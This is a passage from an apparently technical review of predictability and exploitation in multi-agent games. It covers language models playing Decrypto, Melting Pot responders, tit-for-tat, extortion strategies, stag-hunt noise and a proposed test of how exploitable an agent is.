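| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 37% | 17.3 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 8.3 | 47% | 18.7 | 3% |
| GloVe | 9.0 | 20% | 20.0 | 0% |
| Word2Vec | 8.0 | 40% | 20.0 | 0% |

The embedding programs, which never misunderstand a partner with the same embedding, lost all ten games as Bob because of miscommunication. DeepSeek-R1 intercepted human hints better than any other program but was almost as bad as the embedding programs at decoding them for its team. Only Claude had nearly as few miscommunications as the human decoders.

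Lupu and colleagues write that people won 33% of games "against even the strongest Eve agents", but their table shows a win rate of 40% in the original games and 20% against the strongest interceptors in the replays. The 33% may come from the average over all nine interceptors they tested, which is about 34%. With only ten games, these rates are imprecise. Four wins in ten are compatible with a true win rate from about 12% to 74%.

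Replays also don't let the human players adapt to the models. A human Alice could have given more obscure hints after seeing DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly intercept her, or plainer ones after seeing Claude misunderstand her. The replays may therefore exaggerate both how easily models intercept people and how badly models work with them.

### Predicting what the opponent will guess

In another test, language models playing Alice chose their hints and then predicted Eve's guess. Eve actually intercepted about 52% of the time, but all the tested models except Llama 3.1-70B predicted an interception on nearly every turn, including the first, when Eve has no basis for a guess. Reminding the models that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference.

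These models seem to have judged the hints as if Eve could also see the keywords. They also failed to act on their own predictions, since an Alice who expects an interception should choose other hints. The mistake would not show up in accuracy alone, because a model that always predicts the true code is right whenever Eve intercepts, which is about 52% of the time. Llama scored lower on accuracy than the models that made this mistake.

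In a related test, Eve guessed the four keywords, learned the real ones, and then had to say what she had believed before. In a separate prompt, she had to say what a second interceptor would have believed. Most models avoided the mistake of answering with the real keywords, but none reproduced its own earlier guess more than 10% of the time.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still relies on these results and reports that reasoning models do worse than older ones. This is true of the tests about beliefs but not of the game as a whole, because the reasoning models Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 were best at intercepting human hints and had the highest win rates as decoders.

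Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) report newer scores in *ToM2Vec*. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B to anticipate what another player is thinking. Before it reasons in words, the model produces ten vectors that summarise the other player's likely reasoning. Training rewards the model for making these vectors similar to vectors from that player's actual reasoning, not for success in the game.

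Over 1,000 samples per role, this training raised the model's win rate from 10.4% to 14.8% as Bob and from 87.4% to 93.5% as Eve. A version that described the other player's thoughts in words reached 13.6% and 93.0%, so most of the gain in Decrypto didn't depend on the vectors. The other players were always Qwen3-8B too, so the results don't show whether the training would help with an unfamiliar partner. The model is also too small for the results to show how the strongest models of late 2026 would play.

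## When being predictable supports cooperation and when it invites exploitation

In Decrypto, Alice and Bob do worse whenever Eve reads their hints correctly. In other games, an agent may benefit when another player can predict her, and may even gain by making herself easy to predict. Comparing different games with the same predictor shows this difference most clearly.

### One predictor in three games

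Like the last-action predictor, a *last-action responder* predicts that the agent will repeat her last choice, but it then picks the action that gives it the highest payoff against that choice. It copies her last choice in the coordination game with heads and tails, where it benefits from matching, and in matching pennies, where it plays the side that wins by matching.

The third game is the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players decide in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, use these payoffs:

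| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Within a single round, defecting scores 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so the responder always defects. If both players reason this way, each scores 0, although they could have scored 1 each by both cooperating.

The next table shows the agent's average payoff per round against the responder, worked out from the rules and leaving out the first round.

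| The agent | Coordination | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one option | 1 | −1 | −1 if she cooperates, 0 if she defects |
| Alternates | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The responder makes the same moves in the first two games, but the agent's best plan in one is her worst in the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the responder defects whether it expects cooperation or defection, so the agent can't get it to cooperate by reliably cooperating herself. A responder that looked more than one round ahead might cooperate, provided the agent gave it a reason to.

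### The responder in Melting Pot

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a public test suite that includes this responder. Developers may train their agents together in more than 50 environments for as long as they like. The suite then tests the agents with unfamiliar programs in over 250 scenarios.

In one family of environments, two players walk around a map and collect tokens, and each colour of token stands for an option such as rock, paper or scissors. When one player fires a beam at the other, both receive rewards based on the tokens they hold. Each player starts with one token of every colour, so a player who has picked up five rock tokens counts as playing rock 75% of the time, and paper and scissors 12.5% each.

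Agapiou and colleagues expect the responder to be an easy partner in the coordination version because it adapts to the agent. They also use the same rule in Running With Scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors where a pure win is worth 10 points. There the responder is a hard opponent, because an agent that keeps collecting rock will keep meeting paper. If both players have picked up five tokens of their chosen colour, the agent loses about 3.9 points each time. The suite has no last-action responder for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but one scenario has a partner that typically defects, as such a responder would.

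An agent who works out the responder's rule can exploit it. After playing rock, she expects paper, so she plays scissors. In the next encounter, the responder plays rock to beat scissors, and she plays paper. She wins every encounter this way, just as an alternating team beats the last-action predictor.

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent built on GPT-4 that looks for such rules. The agent writes plain-language guesses about its opponent's strategy and uses each guess to predict the opponent's next choice. Each prediction moves the guess's score 30% of the way towards +1 if correct, or towards −1 if wrong. The agent relies on a guess once its score reaches 0.7. From a starting score of zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, and a single wrong one always brings the score back below 0.7.

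Only the agent and PlanReAct, a language-model agent that plans before it acts, consistently earned positive rewards against the responder. OPRE, a reinforcement learning method designed for an earlier version of the game, earned rewards near zero in every scenario. A team that beats one simple predictor may therefore have learned that predictor's patterns without becoming harder to predict.

### Reciprocity as a convention that protects itself

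In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round, then copies the partner's previous move. This strategy is as easy to predict as always cooperating, but a partner who predicts it has a reason to cooperate. The table gives totals over five rounds, with the agent's first and the partner's second.

| The partner | Agent always cooperates | Agent plays tit-for-tat |
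|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Defects only in the last round | 3, 6 | 3, 6 |
| Alternates, defecting first | −1, 8 | 1, 4 |
| Always defects | −5, 10 | −1, 2 |

Against an unconditional cooperator, the partner earns more each time it defects. Against tit-for-tat, the partner's worst plan in the table is to defect every round, and its best is to cooperate until the final round and then defect. The tit-for-tat agent never finishes more than 3 points behind, because it defects in the round after each defection by its partner.

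An agent is vulnerable in the last round because it cannot retaliate afterward. Melting Pot makes the end hard to anticipate. After the first 1,000 steps, the game ends with probability 0.1 after every further 100 steps.

How well tit-for-tat works also depends on how much the partner cares about later rounds. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) compares three replies to tit-for-tat in an indefinitely repeated game: always cooperating, alternating between cooperation and defection, and always defecting. Each player receives 0.2 for mutual cooperation and −0.2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector receives 0.3 and the partner −0.3. The discount factor γ is the weight a player gives each round relative to the one before. When γ is 0.99, always cooperating yields a total of 20, alternating 0.151 and always defecting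 −19.5. The three are equal when γ is 0.2, and below that, always defecting is best. The last-action responder behaves like a player with γ at zero, so tit-for-tat can limit its gains but can't get it to cooperate.

Accidental defections are another problem. After a single accident, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting indefinitely and average half a point per round instead of 1. Agapiou and colleagues include a tit-for-tat partner that sometimes defects without cause, and recommend forgiving it. With tit-for-tat partners, the GPT-4 agent from *Hypothetical Minds* scored higher than all the other programs, which Cross and colleagues attribute to steadier cooperation and some forgiveness. It also learned to punish partners that defected at first, until they switched to cooperating. OPRE still had the highest rewards across all ten prisoner's dilemma scenarios, possibly because it collected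 tokens more efficiently.

An unconditional cooperator can be safe for a while if other agents mistake it for a reciprocator. Some Melting Pot partners cooperate until the agent defects once, then defect for the rest of the game. Others do the same after a second defection. Until the agent defects, both types behave just like unconditional cooperators. The agent could profit by defecting against tolerant partners, but finding out which ones are tolerant risks losing the cooperation of the strict ones.

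Reinforcement learners can exploit a partner that predictably cooperates. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) paired an agent trained only to cooperate with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 3 points, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone defector got 4 while its partner got 0. The cooperator averaged 0.7 points per round and PPO averaged 3.7. If the cooperator never defected, PPO must have defected in about three-quarters of the rounds.

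The researchers then gave the agent a second, hostile policy and a rule for switching between the two:

1. The agent cooperates and keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what it expects from a cooperative partner. Good behaviour reduces the total, but never below zero.
2. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps.
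3. It resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

The agent sees the partner's actions but not the partner's rewards, so it judges what helps or hurts the partner by estimating what it would earn in the partner's place. With the switching rule, the two players earned a combined 5.99 per round out of a possible 6, while two PPO learners earned 2. The result was the same whether the agent had trained beforehand or was still learning alongside PPO.

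Punishment did less in CleanUp-Lite, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Players can also shoot each other, which puts the target out of action for five rounds. Two PPO learners scored 14 together, PPO and the switching agent scored 16, and PPO and the unconditional cooperator scored 18. The margins of error were as large as 5, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, it's plausible that a partner can't learn which job to do from being shot at.

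### Extortion

With a small change to tit-for-tat, an agent can take advantage of its partner. The agent still defects whenever the partner has just defected, but when the partner has just cooperated, it cooperates with a probability of only three-quarters. In the long run, it cooperates three-quarters as often as the partner, whatever pattern the partner follows.

With the payoffs of Weis and colleagues, each act of cooperation costs the player who makes it 1 and gives the other player 2. If the partner cooperates in a share f of the rounds, the average payoffs are

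partner: 2 × ¾f − f = ½f

agent: 2f − ¾f = 1¼f.

The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.5 per round. The agent then earns 1.25, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. This is called *extortion*, a strategy that makes cooperation the other player's best choice but keeps the larger share of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012.

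Extortion works only against a partner who adapts. If the partner refuses to cooperate on these terms, both players get nothing, and a last-action responder refuses every time. Extortion also fails when both players follow the rule rigidly, because each cooperates only three-quarters as often as the other, so cooperation dies out. But either player could earn more by giving in and cooperating more often, which matters once the players can learn.

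### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues trained small neural networks on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program. Each program had a randomly drawn chance of cooperating in the first round, and another for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents didn't know what kind of opponent they had, so they had to work it out from the moves.

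The researchers tried two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard method in which each agent maximises its own reward. In the other, called *predictive policy improvement*, a network learns to predict the moves and rewards of both players. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards moves that do better in the simulations. Both algorithms led the learning agents to cooperate with each other.

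To find out why, Weis and colleagues split the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple programs. It learned to identify a new opponent during the game and to adopt the best response. This is *in-context* learning, because the agent's behaviour changes while its network stays the same.
2. They froze that network and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion: it led the frozen one to cooperate and took more than half of the reward.
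3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and further training strengthened the change.

The second stage shows the danger of adapting, because an agent that always looks for the best response can be steered by an opponent that controls which response is best. The predictive agent that learned extortion averaged about 0.9 per round, less than it would have got from mutual cooperation, while its A2C counterpart averaged about 1.25. Weis and colleagues can't tell whether A2C found a better way to exploit its opponent or just had an easier opponent.

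In the mixed training, agents must keep adapting because they meet many different programs, and this leaves them open to extortion by other learners. Partway through training, the agents tried extortion at the start of a game and cooperated more as the game went on. They mostly defected against simple programs that did not retaliate.

In two further experiments, the learning agents ended up defecting against each other instead of cooperating. In the first, each agent was told at the start what kind of opponent it faced, and was given the five numbers if the opponent was a simple program. The agents probably no longer needed to adapt during the game, so they could not be extorted. In the second, the agents trained only with each other. For the predictive method, this experiment also replaced the data from simple programs with random moves in the network's first training, so the change of training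 partners may not be the only cause. A2C had no such first training, and its agents also defected.

The evidence is strongest for the predictive method, which the researchers ran ten times in the staged experiment. With A2C, pairs of extortionate agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into mutual defection. All of these results come from small networks playing one game with two choices. Weis and colleagues suggest that larger models, which already learn in context, could come to cooperate in the same way, but they did not test any.

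### How much history should others see?

In the matching game with a predictor, letting the predictor see more rounds can only hurt the team. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's record can also attract good partners. Son and colleagues let 32 learning agents choose whom to play. Before choosing, an agent saw each candidate's last 1, 5 or 10 actions and, in half of the settings, the candidate's identity. Each setting had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds.

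Without identities, the length of the record did not significantly affect how much the agents cooperated at the end, but cooperation took longer to develop with longer records. When the record held a single action, mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds. When it held 5 or 10 actions, mutual cooperation peaked only at about 100,000 rounds, after a period in which defectors did well.

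A candidate that has cooperated once probably isn't a constant defector, but it could be either an unconditional cooperator or a retaliator, so a defector who chooses it risks punishment. Over ten actions the two look different, because the retaliator will usually have punished someone. Defectors who saw ten actions could therefore pick out the unconditional cooperators and avoid everyone else, until those victims learned to retaliate. The record showed what a candidate had done but not what others had done to it, so justified punishment looked the same as unprovoked defection.

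Showing identities did more harm. When agents saw a candidate's identity and only one past action, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of encounters. With 5 or 10 past actions, it was above 50% again and no longer clearly different from the settings without identities. Son and colleagues' explanation for the drop is that a defector needs to learn only that one particular agent is an easy target, while a cooperative agent attracts many partners and has to learn separately how to respond to each.

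In another experiment, agents could not choose their partners and met random neighbours in a network. Dense networks mostly ended in mutual defection. An agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same one twice in a row, so its retaliation seldom reaches the player who provoked it. Being predictable therefore gives an agent little protection when the players who could learn from its behaviour keep changing.

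### Partners who are only unreliable

Quick retaliation can also destroy cooperation that nobody meant to end. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn together and keep experimenting, so each occasionally sees the other defect for no reason. Its main example is the *stag hunt*. Two players who hunt a stag together get 5 each, a player who hunts it alone gets −5, and a player who hunts a hare gets 2 whatever the other does. By Kets and colleagues' best-response threshold, the stag is the better choice only if the partner also chooses it with a probability of at least p* = 0.70. A short run of failed hunts can push an agent's estimate of that probability below 0.70. The agent then switches to hares, and its partner has reason to follow.

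Caution about variable payoffs makes this worse. Suppose the agent values each option at its average payoff minus a tenth of its standard deviation. Only the stag's payoff varies, so only the stag loses value. The threshold probability of the partner hunting stag, above which the agent does too, rises from 0.70 to about 0.74. An agent that guards against an erratic partner as it would against an opponent therefore stops cooperating sooner.

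Ganguly and colleagues propose instead that the agent learn more slowly from stag hunts when its partner is hard to predict. If p̂ is its current estimate of the partner's probability of cooperating, it multiplies those updates by

1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂)).

With β = 1 and p̂ = 0.7, this is 0.83. They argue that the threshold then falls to approximately

p* − β p*(1 − p*) / D,

where D is the difference in payoff between hunting the stag together and hunting it alone, which is 10 here.

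Two of the three values they print for β = 1 don't follow from this formula:

| Game | Original threshold | New threshold as printed | New threshold from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Chicken | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Pure coordination | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

For the stag hunt, the range of estimates at which the agent cooperates grows by 7%, not the printed 17%. The formula is also doubtful, because multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the game and the original threshold unchanged but cuts the predicted improvement to a tenth.

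The experimental results are mixed. Against a partner with a noisy strategy, the agent with β = 1 hunted stags more than 92% of the time, while ordinary PPO did so about 75% of the time. In another test, where 40% of the partner's behaviour was noise, cooperation fell to about 50% with β at 1 or 2 but stayed above 90% with ordinary learning. The paper calls β = 1 risk-seeking in the first test and risk-averse in the second, so β may not have meant the same thing in both. Caution isn't always harmful. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk-averse agents that choose slightly at random cope better with unfamiliar partners in cross-play.

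### Testing whether an agent's habits are exploitable

The staged experiment of Weis and colleagues can serve as a model for a general test. Once training is over, the tester looks for the opponent that can do most with the agents' record:

1. Freeze the agents' networks, so that they can't learn from the test.
2. Let them play a control opponent that can't exploit them, and record their payoff and how often they match.
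3. Train an exploiter to best-respond to them, using the history of earlier rounds and games.
4. Repeat the training with different amounts of memory and several random starts, and keep the strongest exploiter for each amount.
5. Measure the agents' payoff in new games against each of these exploiters, and compare it with the control and with the payoff they could have secured.

The rules of the matching game with two options and no penalty determine the results of an ideal test. The control opponent guesses by tossing a coin.

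| Frozen team | Match rate | Control | Exploiter without memory | Remembers 1 round | Remembers 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats H, H, T, T | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses separate coins | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Draws a new shared secret each round | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

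Without a shared secret, a team can secure 0.25. The first three teams therefore all have an exploitability of 0.25. However, a tester who tried only exploiters with at most one round of memory would rate the team that repeats H, H, T, T as highly as the one with a shared secret. The amount of memory at which the payoff drops shows roughly how long the team's pattern is. If the payoff never drops, the test is less conclusive, because a stronger exploiter might still lower it.

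A second control helps show where the exploiter's advantage comes from. The tester can train an identical exploiter on a different team's records and then play it against this team. If it does as well as the original, the teams probably share a general habit, such as a preference for heads, and the opponent doesn't need this team's record to exploit it.

The test also needs enough rounds. With 1,000 independent rounds per condition and payoffs near 0.5, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 0.022, so a drop of 0.05 would be barely distinguishable from chance.

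Recorded games are enough to train an exploiter only if the team ignores what its opponent does. Agents that learn in context keep adapting even when their weights are frozen, so the exploiter has to play against them and see how they react. The tester should also clear the agents' memory between games, unless the agents would keep it in real use.

Where interests only partly conflict, the exploiter should maximise its own payoff, because a player who only wanted to do damage would defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by always defecting. An unconditional cooperator averages −1 against the best exploiter, which is 1 less than that guarantee, so its exploitability is 1. Tit-for-tat averages 0.98 over 100 rounds, because the exploiter cooperates until the last round, then defects.

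An agent that gives in to the three-in-four extortion rule averages 0.5. That is more than it could secure alone, so measuring only exploitability would not reveal a problem. The loss is visible only by comparison with the 1 that the same agent could earn with a control partner that plays tit-for-tat.
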